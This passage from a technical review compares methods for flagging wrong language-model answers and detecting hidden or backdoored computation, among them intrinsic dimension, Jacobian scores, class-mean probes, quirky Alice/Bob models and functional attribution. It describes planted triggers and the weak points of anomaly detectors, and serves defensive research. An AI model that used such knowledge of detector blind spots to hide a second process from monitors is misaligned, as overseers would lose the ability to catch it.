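As the noise increases, the AUROC on SQuAD falls and then rises, varying by about 0.1, and it is lowest at the default noise level. This pattern is hard to explain by the shape of a basin. Random variation may contribute, because the procedure uses only one draw of noise per answer. It would be better to average EPGS over several draws and choose the noise level on separate data.

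Gaussian noise may not be essential either. Liew and colleagues also tried replacing it with an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, "I just drank a coffee." The AUROC was higher than with noise on two of six tests and at most 0.016 lower on the others. A third variant, which added "Please answer this:", has the same results as noise to four decimal places on all six tests, which looks like an error in the table or the code.

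Even if the curvature explanation is right, EPGS may flag correct answers about rare facts. Liew and colleagues warn that a model may store an obscure fact by rote, which would put a correct answer in the same kind of steep basin as a stubborn error. They consider these false alarms desirable in high-stakes uses because such knowledge is brittle. But someone asking about a rare disease needs to know whether the answer is right, and a score that mostly reflects how common the topic is wouldn't help much. Testing correct answers about rare and common subjects separately would show how often each kind triggers a false alarm.

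### Stability of the next token

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, use a more conventional Jacobian. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far the model's final activation *h* can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen tolerance ε:

δ = ε / ‖J‖_F

Here *J* is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to *h*. It is the softmax Jacobian from HeadEntropy, now applied to next-token probabilities, multiplied by the matrix that converts *h* into logits. If token *i* has probability oᵢ and its row in that matrix is wᵢ, then

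‖J‖_F² = Σ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²

where μ is the average of the rows weighted by probability. The bound can therefore be calculated without automatic differentiation.

For two tokens whose rows are the single numbers 1 and −1, with a tolerance of 1, the bound is 1.4 if both tokens have a probability of 0.5, and about 36 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. So a large bound may only mean that the model is very confident. The bound can also be large when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In 309 varied prompts, the correlation between the bound and the effective number of candidate tokens was 0.95.

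This score measures stability, and Liu and colleagues report no AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. Their results suggest that it would be a poor detector. One test asked how many branches Felix trimmed per tree, on average, if he earned $0.25 per branch and made $60 from 12 trees. The correct answer is 20. Llama 3.1 8B answered the original prompt correctly, with a bound of 8.2. Adding the irrelevant fact that Felix works seven days a week made the answer wrong and raised the bound to 47. Six other variations also gave wrong answers and higher bounds, including one above 49,000.

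The averages follow a similar pattern. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the mean bound was 772 for a group the model answered with 90% accuracy and 1,983 for one it answered with 40% accuracy, so a detector that flagged unstable predictions would tend to flag the wrong group.

Liu and colleagues had more success using the bound to improve prompts. On the harder MMLU questions, revised prompts increased accuracy from 40% to 70% and the mean bound from 1,983 to 2,734. The researchers chose the revisions to improve both accuracy and stability, so the gains don't show that greater stability caused the higher accuracy, and they don't help identify which individual answers are wrong.

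### Stretching and folding in chains of thought

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before answering, and each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next, so a small disturbance can grow over many steps. *Chaos in reason* measures this growth in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by slightly changing the prompt's embeddings and then choosing the most probable token at each step.

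In about 90% of pairs, the original and disturbed runs at first produced identical text, and their activations sometimes moved closer together. Eventually the runs chose different tokens, and their activations quickly diverged. They separated in jumps rather than smoothly and exponentially, so the researchers could not reliably estimate the growth rate that usually defines chaos. The comparison with chaotic systems is therefore mostly qualitative.

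Jacobians help explain how the disturbance survives. In both the attention and feed-forward parts of a block, the largest singular value was above 1 at every layer, so each part can stretch a disturbance in at least one direction. Normalisation counteracts this by rescaling the activation and removing any change along its current direction, which is comparable to folding in a chaotic system. The residual connection bypasses these steps and carries the disturbance forward. Disturbances grew in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank near the end. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial nudge, except for very small nudges, where rounding in 16-bit arithmetic dominated. The Jacobian measurements were similar on a second model, Phi-4-mini.

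The analysis only describes how disturbances spread, and doesn't label answers as right or wrong or test a detector. One could use its data to score answers by counting how many tokens two slightly different runs share before they diverge. But runs can diverge over a harmless choice of wording and still reach the same answer, so early divergence doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is unreliable.

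## Flagging wrong language-model answers by dimension

In 2024, researchers reported that a language model's wrong answers tend to have activations with a higher local intrinsic dimension (LID) than its correct ones. Tests in 2026, mostly on newer models, found almost no difference. Several related scores flag wrong answers better, but they measure how much a model's answers vary or how far apart two groups of activations lie, not the dimension around one input.

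### The LID of an answer's activation

The first use of LID to judge truthfulness came from Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*. They expected correct answers to resemble ordinary human text and therefore to lie on a simpler manifold. A wrong answer would mix the distribution of the human-written prompt with the model's own, which should raise the LID. Their method works as follows:

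1. Have the model answer 2,000 questions from one dataset.
2. At each layer, take the activation at the last token of each answer and estimate its LID from its 500 nearest neighbours among the other answers.
3. Find the layer where the LIDs add up to the largest total, and use the layer after it.
4. Treat a high LID at that layer as a sign of a wrong answer.

They use the following layer because detection accuracy followed the LID's rise and fall with a lag of one or two layers. No step needs labels. The reference points include both correct and wrong answers, so they are not a trusted set.

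Yin and colleagues tried two estimators, the ordinary MLE and a variant called GeoMLE. GeoMLE repeats the estimate with different numbers of neighbours, fits a curve to how the estimate changes with the radius, and extrapolates to a radius of zero. This is meant to correct for uneven density.

The four datasets were TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that link several facts), CoQA (conversations about a passage) and TydiQA-GP (reading comprehension). An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was at least 0.5. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 2 7B without worked examples in the prompt. Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly the probability is spread over the groups. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. SAPLMA is a classifier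 trained on activations.

| Score | CoQA | TydiQA-GP | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, GeoMLE | 0.767 | 0.738 | 0.771 | 0.708 |
| LID, MLE | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.701 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.664 |
| SAPLMA | 0.666 | 0.628 | 0.624 | 0.536 |
| P(True) | 0.638 | 0.608 | 0.471 | 0.444 |

On Llama 2 13B, GeoMLE averaged 0.764 and semantic entropy 0.736. The lead mostly disappeared when the prompt contained five worked examples, and semantic entropy was slightly better on HotpotQA with the 13B model (0.781 against 0.769). LID still has a practical advantage because it needs one answer per question instead of ten.

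This score is probably not local. The 500 neighbours are a quarter of the dataset, and the AUROC kept rising with the number of neighbours until nearly every answer was included. With so many neighbours, the score may mainly reflect how far an answer is from all the others. A comparison with the Mahalanobis distance would have tested this, but the baselines did not include it.

Taking the neighbours from a different dataset made little difference either. On the 13B model, the AUROC was 0.724 to 0.765 with neighbours from a different dataset and 0.745 to 0.763 with neighbours from the same dataset. This makes a detector easier to build, but it also suggests that the fine structure of the data near a question contributes little.

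There is little evidence for the mixing explanation. To produce a mixed answer, Yin and colleagues gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it finish. When the question was who played the title role in the Flint films (James Coburn), the model generated "John Cusack" on its own and "James Garner" when given "James". At the last token, the mixed answer had the highest LID, at 6.98, compared with 5.05 for the model's own answer and 4.79 for the correct one. But averaged over all tokens, the mixed answer had the lowest LID.

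### Later tests

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested LID on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with five question-answering datasets. The average AUROC was 0.530 for Llama and 0.558 for Mistral. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.50 for both models, compared with 0.771 in the original result. Each test set had more than 7,000 questions, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

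Two differences between the studies might explain the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues accepted an answer if it matched the reference exactly or if another language model judged it correct, whereas ROUGE-L can mark a correct answer wrong for being wordy. If wordy answers also have a higher LID, the older ROUGE-L labels would have inflated the score. However, Yin and colleagues report similar results with other measures of correctness. The choice of layer is another possible cause. In the newer models, the pooled dimension often peaks close to the output, so the rule of using the layer after the peak selects a poor one.

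*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. LID had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58 across nine models, even with the sign of the score chosen to favour it. This is a less direct replication because the study used 20 neighbours, which makes each estimate much noisier, and gave the models ready-made correct and incorrect answers instead of letting them write their own. Because every question appeared with both kinds of answer, an answer's nearest neighbour may often have been the opposite answer to the same question.

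The two tests show that the method fails under ordinary changes of model, labels and settings, so it needs testing on the intended model before anyone relies on it. The 2024 results could still be right, since neither test reproduces the original set-up exactly.

### Spread over several sampled answers

EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how much a model's internal states differ when it answers the same question several times. It takes a middle-layer activation for each sampled answer, computes the covariance matrix of these activations, and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues, after adding a small constant to avoid the logarithm of zero. A high score means the answers are spread out, which suggests that the model's uncertainty is high.

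One can also compute the effective rank of the same set of activations. The two scores behave differently, as these examples with two eigenvalues show:

| Eigenvalues | Average logarithm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 0.04, 0.04 | −3.22 | 2 |
| 4, 0.04 | −0.92 | 1.06 |

The first row could represent answers with very different meanings, and the second row could represent slight rewordings of one answer. EigenScore distinguishes these two cases, but effective rank does not because it ignores scale.

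Both scores measure the spread of the model's own answers to one prompt, not the LID around the input. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, spreads the answers out without changing the prompt or its activation. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia every time, the spread is close to zero, whatever the LID of the answer's activation among answers to other questions, so both scores will miss consistent errors like this one.

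In the tests by Wang and colleagues, EigenScore had an average AUROC of 0.550 on Llama and 0.714 on Mistral. Much of the gap came from text after the answer, as Llama often kept writing until it reached the 30-token limit. Asked whether two film-makers had the same nationality, it began with "No", then described both as American and concluded "yes". Cutting off every answer after its first sentence raised EigenScore's AUROC to 0.776 on Llama and 0.740 on Mistral. LID's AUROC rose only to 0.584 on Llama and 0.563 on Mistral.

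With the same truncation, predictive entropy, which uses only the probabilities of the sampled answers and no activations, reached 0.764 and 0.756. EigenScore was slightly better on one model and slightly worse on the other.

The spread of a model's answers can help identify wrong ones without access to the model's internals. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, sampled 150 answers to each of 200 prompts from ten models and converted the text into vectors with a separate sentence encoder. They kept only prompts that a model sometimes answered correctly. Correct answers clustered more tightly than wrong ones, perhaps because there are more ways to be wrong. With labels for 30 to 50 answers, they could classify the rest with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and the share of errors caught) above 90%. This method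 is useful for labelling large collections of answers, but it gives little evidence of how the model computed them.

Some scores measure the spread of activations across the tokens of a single answer, so they don't require repeated sampling. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) describes EigenTrack, which follows the eigenvalues of the activations as the model writes, compares them with the distribution expected from random noise, and feeds the results to a small trained network. A simpler score, from LLM-Check, averages the logarithms of the singular values and needs no training. Cho and colleagues tested this score on GPT-2 Large with TruthfulQA, and its best AUROC across eight layers was 0.53.

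### Dimension while a model reasons

Two 2026 studies estimated the dimension of activations during multi-step reasoning. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models solve grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. At every layer, they collected the last activation at each generation step, pooled these activations across many steps, and computed a single maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) of their dimension. The estimated dimension dipped in the middle layers.

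They interpret the dip as a sign that these layers convert words into abstract rules. In a separate test, they used sequences that share a pattern but not words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". Activations for sequences with the same pattern were most similar in roughly the layers where the dimension was low, and the words were harder to identify from the activations there. This supports their account of the middle layers, but they did not compare the dimension for correct and incorrect solutions.

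In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) treated each response as a path through activation space, with one point per generated token. They estimated each path's dimension with the TLE estimator, using 20 neighbours per point, then averaged over prompts to get one figure per model. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paths often had fewer than ten dimensions in the final layer, but models with lower-dimensional paths did not consistently reason better.

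They then combined the dimension with two other quantities into a "reasoning health" score:

H = log(D_world) · V / exp(0.1 · D_stim)

Here D_stim is the average dimension of the paths, D_world is the dimension of the model's token embeddings, and V is the "information volume", which grows with the spread of the path. The score ranked models much as the benchmarks did, with a rank correlation above 0.9 for each.

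Part of this correlation may come from model size. V equals half the sum of log(1 + d·λᵢ), where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the path's covariance matrix and *d* is the width of the activation, so V increases with width even when the eigenvalues stay the same. For a path with two eigenvalues of 1 and the rest 0, V is 6.9 at a width of 1,000 and 8.5 at 5,000. Larger models are usually wider and usually do better on benchmarks. Ma and colleagues compared the full score with versions missing some components, but a comparison with the number of parameters would be more informative. They describe the score as correlational.

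The studies also disagree about how dimension changes with depth. Yin and colleagues used one activation per question and found a peak in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues used many steps from many solutions and found a dip there. Ma and colleagues used points from a single response and found a decline towards the output. The models also differed. Dimensions measured on one kind of set do not give a suitable normal range for another.

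A dimension estimate pooled over many inputs can't by itself flag any one of them. If 990 answers have an LID of 10 and ten have an LID of 20, the harmonic mean is 10.05, compared with 10 without the ten unusual answers. Using the pooled value as every answer's score would give an AUROC of 0.5. Ma and colleagues calculate the dimension of each response's path before averaging. That dimension could serve as a score for a single prompt, but they did not test whether it separates right answers from wrong ones.

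Pooled figures can show the opposite relationship. Yin and colleagues had associated higher LID with worse individual answers, but when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, its total LID and its accuracy both tended to increase. A threshold set before fine-tuning would probably flag more correct answers as wrong afterwards.

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, by Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), uses "intrinsic dimensionality" in a different sense, to mean the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model can reach a set accuracy on its training data. To measure it, the researchers wrote solutions to GSM8K problems in 14 styles and fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on each, with up to 30 different limits on the number of trainable parameters. The model needed about 5.2 billion parameters to learn from bare answers, 3.9 million with short explanations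 and 1.5 million with solutions written as executable programs. Styles that needed fewer parameters generally led to higher accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

That quantity is defined for a model and a training task together, and it counts adjustable weights rather than directions in the data. It can't flag a wrong answer because it is the same for every question in the dataset and takes many training runs to measure. The result doesn't imply that correct reasoning has a lower LID.

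### Comparing two class means

*The Confidence Manifold* challenges LID more seriously, because it finds that a much simpler measurement detects wrong answers well. Cho and colleagues ran the correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions through 11 models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token. They used partial least squares to find the directions most strongly associated with the labels, then trained probes on different numbers of these directions. For every model, the probe did best with two to eight directions. With GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.758 with three directions and 0.621 with 32.

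Within those directions, a trained probe was unnecessary. One can average the activations of the correct answers, average those of the incorrect answers, and check which mean a new activation is closer to. This table compares the AUROCs on four of the models:

| Model | LID | Class means, all coordinates | Class means, 8 directions | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.513 | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
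| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.512 | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.515 | 0.871 | 0.924 | 0.912 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.561 | 0.842 | 0.913 | 0.916 |

LID can miss such a difference. Suppose the activations of correct answers form a round Gaussian cloud centred on (0, 0), and those of wrong answers form an identical cloud centred on (3, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing distances to the two means gives an AUROC of 0.98. But the clouds are mirror images, so LID estimates from the combined data have the same distribution in both and give an AUROC of 0.5.

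The comparison isn't entirely fair to LID, because the class means require labelled errors. With Qwen2 7B, as few as 25 labelled answers gave an AUROC of 0.78, and 100 gave 0.87. But a detector that has only trusted examples can calculate just one of the two means, so it would have to use a score such as the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't take into account the direction in which errors lie.

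The figure of two to eight dimensions counts the directions that help predict a label, while the activations had an estimated dimension of 8 to 12 at the best layer. A single direction came within 0.07 of the best AUROC on every model. Extra directions probably hurt because the probe had a limited number of labels to learn from, so the best number of directions may change with the amount of data. In a second test with different settings, Qwen2 7B did best on TruthfulQA with 12 directions.

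Cho and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect behaviour. Qwen2 7B's error rate was 61% when they pushed its activations one way along the probe's direction as it wrote, and 52% when they pushed them the other way. Random directions had almost no effect. To measure how many dimensions matter causally, they swapped parts of the activations between correct and incorrect answers in five models, and found that swapping one to five dimensions worked best. However, the swaps were designed to change the prediction of a classifier that reads the activations, so they don't establish how many dimensions the language model itself uses.

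The biggest limitation for a detector is that the models did not write the answers. An activation may indicate that a supplied statement is false without showing how a model makes its own mistakes. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, the class-mean detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers but only 0.688 on answers that Qwen2 7B chose.

The directions also depend on the dataset. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, the AUROCs were 0.18 to 0.47, so the probes tended to rate wrong answers above correct ones. Training on several datasets at once raised the average on the first three to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters, but barely helped the GPT-2 models.

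For ordinary questions, it may be enough to ask the model whether its answer is true. With Qwen2 7B, this method, called P(True), had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard datasets, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 for the class means of the activations. On TruthfulQA, P(True) fell to 0.48 while the class means reached 0.93. Access to activations therefore helps most when the model repeats a common misconception.

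### Choosing a layer automatically

A trained detector still needs activations from some layer, and pooled dimension may be more useful for choosing that layer than for judging answers. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID). It uses TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the whole dataset's activations at each layer, then selects the layer at the first peak, unless the dimension climbs steadily to a higher value over the next layers (seven by default). The idea is that the first peak reflects the meaning of the text, while a later and often higher peak reflects the choice of the next word.

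The method doesn't need labels, but the detector does. At the selected layer, the researchers trained a small neural network on 9,000 labelled answers. These are its average AUROCs on the five question-answering datasets, with answers cut off after the first sentence:

| How the layer was chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.875 | 0.869 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.875 | 0.866 |
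| Highest dimension | 0.850 | 0.840 |
| Highest effective rank | 0.821 | 0.752 |

The obvious alternative to FEPoID is to train a detector at every layer and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. FEPoID does no better than this on Llama and only slightly better on Mistral. It takes about 10 seconds rather than 30 to process all 32 layers, but that time saving is small for someone who has already collected thousands of labels.

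FEPoID's advantage was larger for detecting faulty summaries. Its average AUROC was 0.608 on Llama and 0.771 on Mistral, compared with 0.591 and 0.712 for choosing the layer with the lowest validation loss. FEPoID is a reasonable default when there are too few labels to compare layers reliably, although these experiments always had thousands of labels.

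## Testing for unusual computation when the input looks ordinary

To test a detector of unusual computation, researchers need to know which internal process produced each output. They therefore train a model to have a second process that a cue switches on, and label each output by whether the cue was present.

### Planting a second process

In December 2023, EleutherAI published a set of "quirky" language models that can be used for this kind of test. The model should answer as accurately as it can if the prompt names Alice, and follow a particular faulty rule if it names Bob. In the addition task, as Keenan and colleagues describe it, the model judges sums true or false, and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the answer. Alice accepts 12 + 14 = 26, whereas Bob accepts 12 + 14 = 36. The most interesting case is a sum such as 12 + 14 = 50, which both reject. The output is the same either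 way, as with the diamond in Christiano's vault, so only the process behind it can be unusual.

The cue is a reliable label only if the model has learned two processes. Sometimes training fails and the model answers Alice's and Bob's questions alike. The two processes may also overlap heavily. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch to another language, in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. It identified the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in normally choosing the output language. The two lists had roughly three to six heads in common, depending on the model. The backdoor seems to reuse the model's existing language machinery instead of adding its own, so a detector may have only a small difference to find.

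### Detectors on the quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report the most thorough test on quirky models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on separate datasets. Five covered arithmetic, and the others covered city populations, hemispheres, science questions (SciQ), text sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, NLI).

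They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names, and split the data as follows:

- The trusted set contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with the first four Alice-like names.
- The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter, with the last twelve names of each kind.

The two sets had no questions or names in common, so the detector had to accept hard questions with Alice-like names and flag hard questions with Bob-like names without having seen either before. But the language model had trained on all the names and on questions of every difficulty.

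Johnston and colleagues gave the detectors two main kinds of features, residual stream activations and estimates from attribution patching. Attribution patching estimates how much the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits would change if an attention head's output were replaced with its average. For example, if a head's output is (3, 1), its average is (1, 1), and the gradient of the gap is (0.5, 2), the estimated change is (−2 × 0.5) + (0 × 2) = −1. A third kind of feature, probe shift, estimates how much such a replacement would worsen a probe's predictions of the model's answer.

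They scored these features with the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how sparse the data are around a point with how sparse they are around its neighbours. These are the average AUROCs:

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
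| Attribution, LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, LOF | 0.852 | 0.737 |

A probe for common misconceptions reached an AUROC of only 0.642 on Mistral, and a test of how easily rephrasing the prompt changed the answer reached 0.506. Another method also used the unlabelled test cases to find directions in which they varied more than the trusted cases. It raised the AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. That advantage probably depends on anomalies being common in the test data, which they would not be in most real uses.

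The averages conceal a sharp divide between arithmetic and everything else. This table gives the results for LOF, with scores combined across layers:

| Dataset | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
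| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | – | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |

On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averages 0.99 over the five arithmetic datasets and 0.49 over the other five, which is no better than guessing.

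Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on SciQ and hemisphere, so the poor results there don't show a weakness in the detectors. The paper is inconsistent about whether Llama learned the difference on NLI. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their Llama averages match the mean over all ten datasets. Excluding SciQ, hemisphere and NLI would raise the average for the Mahalanobis distance from 0.74 to about 0.86. Most of the detectors did fail on population and sentiment, where they did little better than chance even though Llama followed two rules.

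The detectors did about as well on questions where Bob's rule gives the correct answer as on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so they were not just detecting wrong answers. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 when Bob's rule was correct and 0.790 when Alice and Bob disagreed.

### Names, answers and difficulty

However, the detectors may have been responding to names rather than to unusual computation. EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 on the datasets where the model was strongly quirky, but it used only one name for trusted prompts and one for untrusted prompts. If every trusted prompt contains "Alice", a detector can succeed just by detecting that the word is missing. When Johnston and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral with more names, detection improved only on modular addition and got much worse on many of the other datasets.

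Using more names doesn't fully solve the problem. The model has to sort names into two kinds before it can choose a rule, and a detector can pick up the result of that sorting whether or not the rest of the computation changes. This seems to have happened with modular addition on Mistral, where the detector separated the two kinds of name with an AUROC of 0.999 even though the model barely changed its behaviour between them.

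Two datasets also had an extreme shift in the correct answers. In SciQ, over 99% of answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set. In the population data, "true" was correct for all of the easy Alice-like questions and for none of the hard ones. A detector calibrated on such a trusted set may treat an ordinary "false" as an anomaly. On SciQ, the Mahalanobis distance on Llama had an AUROC of 0.365, so it tended to score normal cases as more anomalous than those with Bob-like names. The shift doesn't always make a detector fail, since LOF still reached an AUROC of 0.987 on Mistral with the population data.

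Harder questions cause a similar shift. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the population questions at layer 16. The direction of greatest variation separated Alice-like from Bob-like cases, and the next direction separated easy from hard questions. A distance score combines both directions. If difficulty puts a normal question five units from the trusted mean, and the name puts an easy Bob-like question four units away, the detector will rank the normal question as more anomalous.

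### What these results imply for LID

Johnston and colleagues correlated the AUROCs of different detectors across datasets and layers. The Mahalanobis distance and LOF, both computed from activations, had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation with the Mahalanobis distance was 0.99 for a detector that counted active features in a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into simpler components), but only 0.60 for LOF on attribution features.

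A neighbour-based LID score uses the same distances between activations as LOF. It will therefore probably succeed and fail on many of the same datasets, and add less to LOF than a score based on derivatives would. But the correlations only describe overall performance, and two detectors that each have an AUROC of 0.8 could still make mistakes on different prompts.

LID can also fail where LOF succeeds, because it discards the scale of the distances. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces* was not the only attempt to use LID on altered images: Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, adapted four detectors of adversarial images, including one based on LID, to images containing a backdoor trigger. They report that the four worked better on triggered images than on adversarial ones. Later results for LID are much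 less consistent. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* scanned the training data of CLIP models for poisoned images, using two types of image encoder. The table compares the AUROC of LID with that of the plain distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour:

| Trigger | ResNet-50, LID | ResNet-50, distance | ViT-B/16, LID | ViT-B/16, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.454 | 0.985 |
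| Colour filter | 0.611 | 0.995 | 0.255 | 0.991 |
| Blended picture | 0.549 | 0.998 | 0.129 | 0.997 |
| Periodic signal | 0.540 | 0.997 | 0.176 | 0.993 |

The likely reason is that LID is very sensitive to a single close neighbour. Suppose a poisoned image has 16 neighbours, the farthest at a distance of 1 and the others at 0.95. The MLE gives an LID of about 19.5. If one of the closer neighbours is instead another poisoned image at a distance of 0.01, the estimate falls to 2.8, while the distance to the 16th neighbour is still 1. In a batch of 1,024 images that includes a poisoned image, the average number of other poisoned images is about one at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and about 0.1 at a rate of 0.01%. The best result in the table, for the patch on ResNet-50, is also the only one at the 0.01% rate.

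If a detector's reference set contains only clean examples, a poisoned input will have no other poisoned examples among its neighbors. An untrusted reference set, or a trusted one with a few undetected anomalies, could include such neighbors, and this could reverse whether anomalous inputs get higher or lower LID scores than ordinary ones.

### The nearest thing to a Jacobian test

EleutherAI tested one feature that comes close to a Jacobian score. For each attention head, it took the norm of the gradient of the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. Because the gap is a single number, its Jacobian with respect to the head's output has one row and therefore one nonzero singular value, which equals this norm. The detector then applied the Mahalanobis distance to the norms of all heads in a layer. These are the AUROCs on Mistral, using layer 31 for the gradient norms and all layers combined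 for the activations:

| Dataset | Gradient norms | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.939 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.727 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.552 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.789 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.831 | 0.988 |
| NLI | 0.936 | 0.568 |
| Sentiment | 0.539 | 0.687 |
| SciQ | 0.368 | 0.595 |

The gradient norms are worse on every dataset except NLI, where they are far better. EleutherAI chose layer 31 because it had the best average result, so a detector built without labelled anomalies might do worse. Other attribution features also did well on NLI, which suggests that the advantage there comes from using derivatives rather than from their size. When detectors could use unlabelled test cases, the gradient norms averaged 0.688, compared with 0.936 for activations.

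This is a very limited version of a Jacobian spectrum, because it records one number per head and measures only sensitivity that affects the final answer. A full spectrum between two hidden layers could contain more information, but these results give little reason to expect it to beat a detector that uses activations directly.

### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues take a different approach, which they call functional attribution. They change the model's weights slightly and check whether its behaviour on a new input changes in step with its behaviour on trusted inputs. The idea is that two inputs that rely on the same parts of the model should react similarly when those parts change. The method works as follows:

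1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Run the unchanged model on the new input and record its answer.
3. Repeatedly nudge the weights. Each step adds random noise, follows the gradient towards a lower loss on the sampling set, and pulls the weights back towards their original values.
4. After each step, record the loss on every reference example and on the new input. The loss measures how poorly the changed model predicts the answer that the original model gave.
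5. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each reference example.
6. Average the correlations. A low average suggests an anomaly.

Suppose the losses on a trusted example after each of three steps are 1, 2 and 3. If the losses on a new input are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation between the two sets is 1. If the new input's losses are instead 2, 1 and 2, the correlation is 0, and whatever makes the trusted answer less certain doesn't seem to have the same effect on the new one.

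For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

gᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g′

where *g* and *g′* are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, *H* is the Hessian of the trusted loss, and β and γ are settings that control how far the weights wander. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must mainly use "flat" directions, in which the weights can change without harming normal performance. Normal answers depend more on steep directions. If the gradients for normal and anomalous inputs lie entirely in different eigenvectors of *H*, the covariance is zero.

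Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could calculate the full Hessian. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for normal images, while triggered images required 1,605 directions to reach 90%. The separation was far from complete, however, since a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15. The researchers also acknowledge that the approximation isn't strictly valid for real networks, whose Hessians have many zero eigenvalues.

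Functional attribution uses geometry in the space of weights, whereas the Jacobian spectrum and LID describe the space of inputs or activations. The success of functional attribution is therefore not evidence that a Jacobian or LID score would work. For example, a trigger that only adds a constant vector to the output leaves the input Jacobian unchanged, but functional attribution could detect it because changing the weights that produce that vector affects the output only when the trigger is present.

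### Results on backdoored image classifiers

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image classifiers and defences. Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of dataset and attack, with a trigger in 5% of the training images. They measured the defence effectiveness rating, which rewards a defence for reducing the attack's success rate and penalises it for reducing accuracy on clean images:

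rating = (reduction in attack success − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2

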